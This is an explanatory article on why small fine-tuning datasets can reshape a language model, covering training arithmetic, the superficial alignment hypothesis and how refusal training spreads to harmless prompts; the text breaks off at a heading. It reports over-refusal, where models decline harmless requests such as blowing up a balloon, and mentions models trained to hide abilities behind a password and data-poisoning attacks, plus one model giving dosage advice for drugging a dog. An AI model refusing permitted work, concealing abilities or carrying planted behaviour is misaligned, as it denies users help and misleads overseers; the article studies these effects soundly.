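# Why small amounts of fine-tuning data can reshape a language model, and why adding correct data can make it worse

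## Fine-tuning data, and what "small" and "correct" mean

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a chosen set of examples, after the model has learned from a very large body of text. It turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. The examples can also change how the model answers questions that their writers never had in mind. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests, most of them paired with a refusal. A few hundred such pairs made the models much safer. Larger amounts also made them refuse harmless questions that looked harmful, such as "How can I kill weeds?", which is known as over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found over-refusal with even less data. After training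 on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, a model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed their refusals by hand, and each was a reasonable reply to its request. Yet training on the full set made the models worse at something nobody had meant to change. Understanding how this can happen is easier with a description of what training does with an example. It also helps to define "small" and "correct", because people who write about fine-tuning use both words in several senses.

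### The stages of training

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest of them. A model gets its general command of language and most of its knowledge from this stage. It does not yet respond to users in a consistent way, and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

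Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction task and changes the text. Each example is now a prompt with a response, and the model learns to imitate the response. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, define it for a mixture of general instructions and refusals. In slightly different notation, their formula reads:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\log p_w\left(r_{k,i} \mid q_k,\, r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,i-1}\right)$$

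Here $w$ stands for the weights and $N$ for the number of examples in the mixture. Example $k$ has a prompt $q_k$ and a response of $n_k$ tokens, of which $r_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th. The term $p_w$ is the probability the model gives to that token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The outer sum, divided by $N$, averages over all the examples, both general instructions and refusals. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model already gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, so the least probable tokens add the most. The loss measures only how probable the written response is under the model, not whether it is true or what the developer intended. Both kinds of example adjust the same weights, so an update that makes a refusal more probable after one prompt can make it more probable after another.

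In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, a person or a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. In the classic form, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) summarises, people rank a model's outputs, and a separate reward model learns from the rankings to score new ones. Where software can check a result, developers often do without the rankings. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a program compares mathematical answers with the known solution and rewards code only if it passes every test. In *K2-Horizon*, the model attempts a task several times, and the "advantage" of each attempt is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard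 deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the tokens in the successes more probable and those in the failures less probable. When all eight succeed, their rewards are identical, and the developers discard the group.

The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another fully documented family of models, which went through SFT first, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, then RL. The largest K2-Horizon model went through RL before a final round of SFT.

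Many experiments in this field, including those of Bianchi and colleagues, use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only two narrow matrices for each chosen layer, whose product is added to that layer's weights. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, training two matrices of rank 16 means adjusting about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Four senses of "small"

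A developer who calls a set of examples small may mean its share of the examples in the mixture, its share of the tokens, its absolute count, or its size relative to the pretraining data. A set can easily be small by one of these measures and large by another. The table describes adding 1,000 examples of another kind to ordinary examples with 300-token responses, for a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens.

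| Added data | Ordinary examples | Share of examples | Share of tokens | Size next to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 refusals of 30 tokens | 99,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 3 parts in a billion |
| 1,000 refusals of 30 tokens | 4,000 | 20% | 2.4% | 3 parts in a billion |
| 1,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens | 99,000 | 1% | 25% | 1 part in a million |

The same 1,000 refusals make up 1% of the fine-tuning examples when mixed with 99,000 ordinary ones and 20% when mixed with 4,000. The worked solutions are 1% of the examples, but they are much longer, so they supply a quarter of the text the model learns to imitate. All of this data is tiny compared with the pretraining data.

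Whether a quarter of the tokens has a quarter of the influence depends partly on how the loss is averaged. The SFT formula above sums over tokens, so a long response has more weight than a short one. In RL, Ettinger and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in a batch, which also gives long attempts more weight, whereas *K2-Horizon* averages within each attempt first, so that long and short attempts count equally.

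In real mixtures, too, a small share of the data can be a large number of examples. For Bianchi and colleagues, 3% of the data meant a few hundred safety examples. In the SFT mixture for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, safety data has a similar share, about 4%, but that is 89,642 examples out of 2,268,468. The same mixture has just 290 examples about the model's own identity, roughly one in 7,800. The number of examples is also ambiguous, because the mixture repeats many of its mathematics prompts sixteen times with different responses, and training passes over the whole set twice. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 330 billion tokens of SFT data, which is a very large corpus but only about 2% of the size of its pretraining.

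### Four senses of "correct"

A response can be correct because its statements are true or because its final answer is right. Many automatic checkers test only the final answer, which can be right even when the argument is faulty. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, built a set of Greek reasoning examples by having a model solve each problem from scratch and keeping the solution only if its answer matched the known one, without checking the steps. In their view, a reasoning example is useful because of its structure, meaning whether the text tries a candidate, notices a flaw and corrects it, or merely justifies a conclusion already reached. They scored structure separately, giving 40% of the weight to signs of backtracking, 25% to signs of checking, 25% to continuous prose, 10% to length and none to correctness. Papers in this literature often use "quality"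 to mean properties like these, so "high-quality data" need not be accurate.

A third sense of "correct" is that a rater approved the response. The rater may be a person, as when Bianchi and colleagues reviewed their refusals, or another model. Raters usually look at one response, or compare a few, and approve what suits the prompt. The scale they use also affects whether guessing is rewarded. For factual questions that have an answer, *K2-Horizon* gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for admitting ignorance, so a guess earns more on average than an admission whenever its chance of being right is above one in four. For questions that the model ought to decline, the reward for admitting ignorance is 1, which discourages guessing.

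Last, an example can be correct in the sense that it teaches the intended lesson. Nobody can establish this by inspecting the example alone, because it also depends on the model and the rest of the training data. For example, a user might ask how to blow up a house, and the response might decline, adding that explosions kill people and that destroying a home is a crime. The statements are true, an automatic checker would expect a refusal, and a human reviewer would approve the wording. The developer wants the model to learn to decline requests for help in hurting people, but the example fits equally well with a cruder rule of declining any request that contains "blow up". Both rules make the response probable, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Following the cruder rule raises the loss only if the data also includes an example that contradicts it, such as a plain answer about blowing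 up a balloon.

Kim and Kim describe a prompt as carrying two signals, intent and surface wording. They use this distinction to reason about influence and don't claim that the network separates the two. If alarming words and harmful intent always occur together in a training set, nothing in the data favors one signal over the other.

### Measuring a side effect

A side effect is a change in behaviour outside the kind of task the added data was meant to teach. The basic way to measure one is with a held-out test, a set of prompts absent from training, which researchers give to models trained with and without the added data. The prompts need to cover more than the intended effect. Bianchi and colleagues tested several sets of harmful requests, along with 50 safe prompts with alarming wording and 50 ordinary instructions kept out of training. Without the safe prompts, they would have counted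 the refusals as a success and missed that the model also refused harmless requests. Overlap between training and test data can also spoil the comparison, so Ettinger and colleagues removed training examples that shared at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences.

The judge that scores a model's replies also needs checking. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and then gave them harmful requests. Some replied with a single letter, as they had learned to do, and an automatic safety judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Judging by the scores alone, these models had become less safe, when in fact they had lost the ability to hold a conversation. Changing the benchmark or the judge could also change the conclusion about what fine-tuning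 had done.

Researchers test the effect of one ingredient by running an ablation, in which they remove or alter that ingredient and repeat the training. Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests and the explanations fixed and varied only whether the response also contained a stock phrase of refusal, which is about as well controlled as an ablation gets. Ablations on whole data sources are harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues started from 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more from one source at a time, so a model with an added source saw more data as well as different data. Keeping the total fixed avoids this problem but requires removing other data from the mixture.

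The same recipe often gives different results when it is run twice, although all of these comparisons assume that it doesn't. A number called the random seed controls the element of chance in fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters as the two main ways the seed affects a model. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed, its average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe that they had been interpreting. The usual error bars don't include this variation between runs, because they only estimate how much a score might change with a different sample of test questions, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos put at 3.4 points either way.

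With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, they estimate the number of runs $n$ that each recipe needs for a reliable verdict on a difference $\Delta$:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. These figures are rough, because three runs give only a loose estimate of the standard deviation and the low score looks more like an occasional collapse than evenly spread noise. The noise also depends on what is measured, and the model's habit of reasoning in Greek did not vary at all across the same three runs.

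Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found similar instability in a safety test. Five fine-tunes of one small model, on the same data and with the same settings, complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests. The seed affected the size of the change from the original model but not its direction. Chance also affects a finished model's answers, because most systems pick each token partly at random. Across repeated tests of unchanged models, Ettinger and colleagues measured standard deviations from about 0.2 points on the steadiest benchmark to 1.5 on the noisiest.

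Fine-tuning large models is expensive, so few studies compare results across several seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, could not afford eleven runs per recipe. A difference of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a side effect, unless the same shift appears in other models or grows steadily with the amount of data.

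## How a few examples bring out abilities the model already has

Some effects of small datasets are too large to come from the choice of random seed. In a 2023 experiment, researchers added 30 conversations to a training set of 1,000 single question-and-answer pairs, and the model's failures in live dialogue fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the model probably had the ability already and the examples brought it out. Researchers call this elicitation, as distinct from teaching, which gives a model an ability it lacked.

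### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran this experiment and explained the result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". "Alignment" here means the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. It has learned from textbooks, arguments, jokes and explanations, so it can already write in any of these styles, and fine-tuning teaches it which one to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

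That conclusion also requires that choosing among ways of answering takes little information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show how this can be true. A learner starts with eight possible rules that it considers equally likely. An example that fits only one of them removes three bits of uncertainty, since $\log_2 8 = 3$, and the learner can apply that rule to every later question. In the paper's illustration, a model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", with "A simple addition problem" or with "2 × 2". One sample answer shows which kind the user wants, without teaching any arithmetic.

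### A thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a writing forum and 50 standard language tasks, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. The prompts covered as many subjects as possible, while the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

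Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer more than half the time. A more telling result is that they tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

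Further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model suggested that adding good data does little by itself. Zhou and colleagues increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold, and ChatGPT's ratings of the answers stayed flat. When they removed the filters for quality and style but kept the number of examples at 2,000, the ratings fell by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's answers also improved during training while its predictions of held-out Stack Exchange text got worse. Because the loss, which measures prediction error, was such a poor guide to answer quality, the researchers chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

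### Prompts in place of training

If fine-tuning only selects a way of answering that the model already has, a good prompt should be able to do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave pretrained models a prompt called URIAL, which placed general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total, before each question. OpenAI's models rated the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. The weaker Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt, below the 4.47 of its fine-tuned version.

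Lin and colleagues also examined which tokens fine-tuning changes by taking answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model and checking how its pretrained version ranked each token, given the preceding text. The pretrained model ranked the same token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens whose ranks differed most were mostly words that convey style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". This comparison overstates how similar the two models' full answers would be, because the pretrained model always continues from the fine-tuned model's words. Changing one early token from "Here" to "cannot" can turn a helpful answer into a refusal, even though both models may then favor the same token at nearly every later position.

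Prompting did less well than full training on a harder test, MT-Bench, which follows each question with a second one and scores replies out of 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pretrained version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL, while the finished GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Most of the difference came from the second question. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

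Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues had the model choose each token. Their settings always take the most probable token and penalise repetition. With these settings, a pretrained Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The prompt therefore contributed less than it had seemed to, which makes it more plausible that the model gained these abilities in pretraining. Removing the questions from the prompt and keeping the sample answers hardly changed the score, but pairing the questions with answers from unrelated categories lowered it from 6.99 to 4.13. The model evidently drew on the style of the answers, and did badly when that style did not suit the question.

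### Where more data keeps helping

A thousand examples are probably not enough for everything, since Ettinger and colleagues used more than two million to fine-tune an Olmo 3 model. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This relationship can hold only over a limited range because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but within that range accuracy had not levelled off.

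The conflict with LIMA's flat curve comes largely from the choice of measure. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. Helpfulness ratings can therefore level off while accuracy is still rising, although on questions that need several steps, GPT-4o's preferences agreed with accuracy.

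They then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training data grew to the full set. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved the models' reasoning, or at least their ability to apply it. The dispute is mainly about the difference between these two. A defender of the hypothesis can call writing out the steps a "format" and say that the models became more reliable at something they could already do. Rising accuracy can't settle the dispute until someone defines "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format".

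### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the disputed words with a quantity. The complexity of a task, at a given score, is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. If the program may use a model's weights $w$, the definition becomes:

$$C(T_\delta \mid w) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_w) \geq \delta\,\}$$

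Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, and $P_w$ the program $P$ with access to the weights. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

There is no general way to find the shortest program, but any program that works puts an upper limit on the shortest one's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contain either a prompt with examples, training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or trained LoRA matrices. A program's length includes the script and its data but not the model or standard software libraries. They used the model to compress the text, so the text's compressed length is its training loss in bits.

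The experiments used three pretrained models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), translating English to French, and following instructions with requirements that software can check, such as using only lowercase letters (IFEval). BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a reference translation.

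| Pretrained model | Task | Score reached | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 67.6% (its best) | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instructions | 68.5% (its best) | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |
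| SmolLM3 3B | Mathematics | 58.4% (its best) | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

Without any adaptation, none of the three models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. The program that raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2% is as long as a short paragraph, and most of it is the Python script, which leaves fewer than 200 bytes for the examples. For SmolLM3, the upper limit on the program's length is about the size of the entire model. This limit is probably very loose, because the mathematics training data compresses to about 4 megabytes, and a program could in principle contain the data and repeat the training.

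Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B after all their fine-tuning and RL. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits gave these models almost no further gain. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and later training makes them reachable with shorter programs. However, the later training included material from the GSM8K and IFEval training sets, and they acknowledge that this could account for part of the drop in program length.

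This answers the complaint about vague terms, since anyone can measure a program's length and its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to the finding that accuracy keeps rising with more data by arguing that each score has its own complexity. Raising Olmo 3 32B's score from 72.2% to 78.4% required a program about 275 times as long. With this response, they concede much of what Raghavendra and colleagues had argued, because it means that a few examples are enough for a good score but not necessarily for the best one.

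The new version sets no length below which a program counts as short, so an experiment can place a task on a curve but cannot refute the hypothesis as a whole. The claim that fine-tuning teaches style is also gone, since a short program might add a style or a useful reasoning trick. Nobody has measured how long the programs would have to be without a model. The best evidence that they would be long is indirect. Starting from random weights, the same methods got an Olmo 3 7B model to solve only 1.1% of the mathematics problems.

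### Telling elicitation from teaching

The claim that a little data was enough because the model already had the ability is circular if the only evidence for the ability is that a little data brought it out. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *The Elicitation Game* by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so they know the ability is there before they try to draw it out.

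For ordinary models, Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much a model learns from its data, in bits:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(w_{i-1};\,x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(w^{*})\right]$$

Excess description length (EDL) is the sum, over all training examples, of the loss on each example just before the model trains on it minus the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the loss is 5 bits on the first example and 1 bit on every later one, and the finished model also averages 1 bit. The EDL is then 4 bits, all from the first example, as one would expect if training elicits an ability the model already has. If the loss instead falls evenly from 5 bits to 1 over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 2,000 bits, and the model probably had something to learn.

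Teaching takes longer when a skill has many parts. In another toy model from Donoway and colleagues, examples arrive at random and a learner must see every part at least once, which takes about 520 examples on average for a skill with 100 parts. They offer these models as illustrations. They also warn that the loss drops quickly while a language model learns the format of the answers, too, so they recommend counting only the answer's tokens.

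Experiments on real models support this. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

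### Tone, refusals, facts and reasoning

The hypothesis applies most easily to tone and layout. An early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. After Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with such requirements, the model could write a marketing plan under prescribed headings, although none of the examples was a marketing plan.

A refusal policy is harder to bring out with a few examples because it involves judging when to decline as well as how. LIMA's training set included 13 refusals, which were enough to teach the wording of a refusal but not the judgment. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. When a user proposed slipping something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and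 explained the dosage. Lin and colleagues expanded the URIAL prompt from three examples to eight, with only one of the five additions concerning safety. Llama 2 7B's safety rating rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its ratings for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement all slipped.

The hypothesis doesn't cover new facts, because no prompt or example can draw out knowledge of an event that happened after pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 such events, and its accuracy on questions whose first step relied on them rose from 27% to 55%.

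Whether a few examples are enough to bring out reasoning depends on the model as much as on the skill. Olmo 3 32B needed so little training to solve school mathematics problems that it must have had most of the ability already, whereas Llama 3 8B still scored below 50% after 1,000 worked solutions. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. It differed from a small ordinary model mainly in words that look like style, such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences. With ordinary assistants, the differences fade as the answer goes on, but here they grew, from about 20% of positions early in the answer to about 30% later. Size alone does not explain this, because a small model trained to reason agreed closely with the large one throughout. Li and colleagues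 conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. However, when the large model began the sentences and a smaller one finished them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's score on four sets of difficult problems, which suggests that much of the skill lies in knowing when to stop and check.

### Why the effect appears where nobody wanted it

The hypothesis explains well why a few hundred examples can change so much, at least for behaviour the model could already produce. It does not predict in which situations the new behaviour will appear. Zhou and colleagues were pleased that LIMA used the style it had learned on tasks missing from its training data. Kim and Kim's model was also applying what it had learned to a new request when it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

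The calculation for the learner with eight rules assumed an example that fits only one rule. The refusal about blowing up a house fits two, one about harm and one about wording. It reduces the uncertainty from three bits to one, and a thousand more examples of the same kind wouldn't remove the last bit. The trained model will still either refuse or help when someone asks about blowing up balloons, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which.

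Fine-tuning sometimes changes a behaviour that seems unrelated to the examples. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a "teacher" model to count letters in lists of words, had it answer unrelated instructions, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those answers, in which a reader would have found nothing about counting. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. It could already count letters to some extent, so this is a case of elicitation.

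## Why a small share of examples can settle a behaviour

A pretrained model can already write a refusal, so a few hundred examples may be enough to make it refuse. That ability doesn't explain why so few examples have so much effect among thousands of ordinary answers, or why refusals spread to some harmless prompts and not others. Part of the explanation is that an example changes the model more when the model predicted it badly. The model rarely refuses before fine-tuning, so each refusal changes it much more than an ordinary answer does.

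### How hard each example pushes

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The gradient of the loss tells the training procedure how the loss would change if a logit rose slightly, and training moves the logit the opposite way. In SFT, as Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) set out in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, this gradient is the predicted probability minus the target:

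$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $p_j$ is its predicted probability. The target $y_j$ is 1 for the token that comes next in the training response and 0 for all others.

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 9,700 ordinary examples and 300 refusals, and assume for simplicity that the model makes a single choice at the start of each response, to refuse or to answer. Before training, it refuses with probability 0.01 whatever the prompt. Each ordinary example then pushes the refusal's logit down by only 0.01, because the model is already almost certain to answer, and all 9,700 together push it down by 97. Each refusal pushes the logit up by 0.99, for a total of 297. Refusals are only 3% of the data, but at the start of training their combined push is about three times as strong as that of the ordinary examples.

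The advantage shrinks as the model learns. When the probability of refusing reaches 0.02, the pushes are 194 down and 294 up, and at 0.03 both are 291. If refusals make up a share $s$ of the mixture, the pushes balance when $s(1-p) = (1-s)p$, which gives $p = s$. A model that could not distinguish the refused prompts from the others would therefore end up refusing 3% of all prompts, while one that distinguished them perfectly would refuse all 300 and none of the rest. A small share of examples can fully determine behaviour only on prompts that the model distinguishes from the others, and the side effects depend on which other prompts it treats the same way.

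### How the push reaches other prompts

Real models draw the line imperfectly, because all prompts use the same weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) contains a first-order formula for what one training step does to another text. For a single choice of token, it amounts to:

$$\Delta z(q') \approx \eta \sum_{q} K(q', q)\,\big(y(q) - p(q)\big)$$

The change in the logits for a prompt $q'$ is a sum over the training prompts $q$. Each term multiplies the gap between target and prediction by $K(q', q)$, which measures how similar the two prompts are to the model. The size of the training step is $\eta$. Two prompts are similar in this sense if the weight changes that affect the output for one also affect the output for the other, even if the prompts look different to a reader. In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) treats the gap as a force that the similarity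 carries from one example to another. Some pairs of examples are nearly interchangeable, some have almost no influence on each other, and some conflict, so that learning one makes the model less confident about the other.

Suppose, in the same illustration, that all ordinary prompts have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0.5 to the refused prompts. At the start, the refusals push the refusal logit on ordinary prompts up by half of 297, about 149, which is more than the 97 pushing it down, so the model begins to refuse ordinary requests slightly more often. This side effect is temporary, because once the model has learned to refuse the harmful requests, the gap on those examples closes and their push fades, while the ordinary examples keep correcting any remaining error. With a similarity of 0.2, the side effect would never start, because the upward push would be 59, which is less than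 97.

The same change to a logit also has a larger effect when the model is undecided. Raising the logit for refusing by 2 takes the probability of refusal from 1% to 7% on one prompt, but from 50% to 88% on another. Huang and colleagues find the same for whole responses, where an update changes the outcome most if good and bad completions are about equally likely. A harmless prompt with an alarming word in it is especially likely to be affected, because it may resemble the refused prompts and the model may already have been unsure about it.

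Lu and colleagues tracked this in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, while they trained it on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. In the early and middle phases of training, the total probability of a list of stock refusals reached about 10% on ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms. That is more than the simple balance would produce, since refusals made up only 4.8% of the mixture. The model's similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming wording stayed high and roughly constant throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to separate them.

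They then added a stage before the safety training that pushed the activations for the two kinds of prompt apart. After that, the same safety data raised the probability of refusing only on harmful prompts. This is good evidence that similarity causes the spread, although they had also used the alarming prompts they tracked in the added stage. Refusals also became less common on four other collections of harmless prompts.

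### The share within a context

The balance between pushes applies to any group of prompts that the model treats alike. Suppose the word "kill" occurs in the prompts for 90 of the 300 refusals and 10 ordinary answers. A learner that relies on this word balances at $90(1-p) = 10p$, so it refuses 90% of prompts that contain it, even though refusals are only 3% of the mixture. The refusal rate therefore depends on the share within a context, meaning the fraction of refusals among the training examples that resemble the prompt.

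Adding 200 answered examples with the word "kill" lowers the share of refusals among examples with that word from 90% to 30%, or 90 in 300. The overall share of refusals falls only from 3% to 2.9%. Adding 200 ordinary examples without the word instead would have the same effect on the overall share but leave the 90% unchanged. A developer who looks only at the proportions of the mixture would see no difference between the two additions.

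*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real models. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from refused requests and keep the harmless wording, such as "Can you help me", then trained models to answer the rewritten versions. One model refused 57% of a set of everyday questions when its training included about 22,000 general instructions, and 21% when 248 of these examples replaced them, though it also complied with harmful requests somewhat more often. In a trained model's internal activations, the harmless questions it refused were closer to the harmless wording from refused requests than the questions it answered were.

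The direction of the effect is consistent with the arithmetic, but the result can't confirm the arithmetic's numbers. Xue and colleagues also weighted the harmful and harmless data separately in the loss, so the raw counts don't give the effective shares.

### Share and count

Refusals make up 3% of a mixture whether there are 30 among 1,000 examples or 3,000 among 100,000, so the opposing pushes from refusals and other examples balance at the same point. If training passes over each set once, the larger mixture gives the model a hundred times as many steps towards that point. It probably also contains a wider range of refused prompts, which helps the model learn what they have in common. Share therefore matters most where two kinds of example compete over the same context. Count matters more where the rest of the data does not cover the context, because the share within that context is then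 close to 100%, however much other data the mixture contains.

Evidence from pretraining suggests that the number of examples can matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a roughly fixed number of planted documents was enough to compromise models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For memorised text, however, the amount of other data matters. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted the same passages into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set memorised them less well. Other data can therefore weaken what a model has learned without contradicting it.

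The order of the data also matters. *Hubble* found that when the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they all appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread out. Memorising a passage differs from adopting a behaviour, but if order affects both in the same way, fine-tuning data has an advantage because it comes last.

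### What the arithmetic leaves out

The totals of 97 and 297 describe the gradient, but most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that plain gradient descent learns rare words more slowly than common ones, and that rarity affects Adam much less. Rare examples may therefore affect the model more than their summed gradient suggests.

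The illustration also treats training as one smooth process over the whole dataset, but the model trains on small batches. With 32 examples in a batch and a 3% share, about 38% of batches contain no refusal, so the pushes arrive unevenly. Training usually ends after a few passes over the data, perhaps before the two sides balance. A prompt also has many features, and a model combines them in ways that counting a single word can't capture.

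The largest simplification is the single choice between refusing and answering, because the model really makes a new prediction at every token.

### The first few tokens

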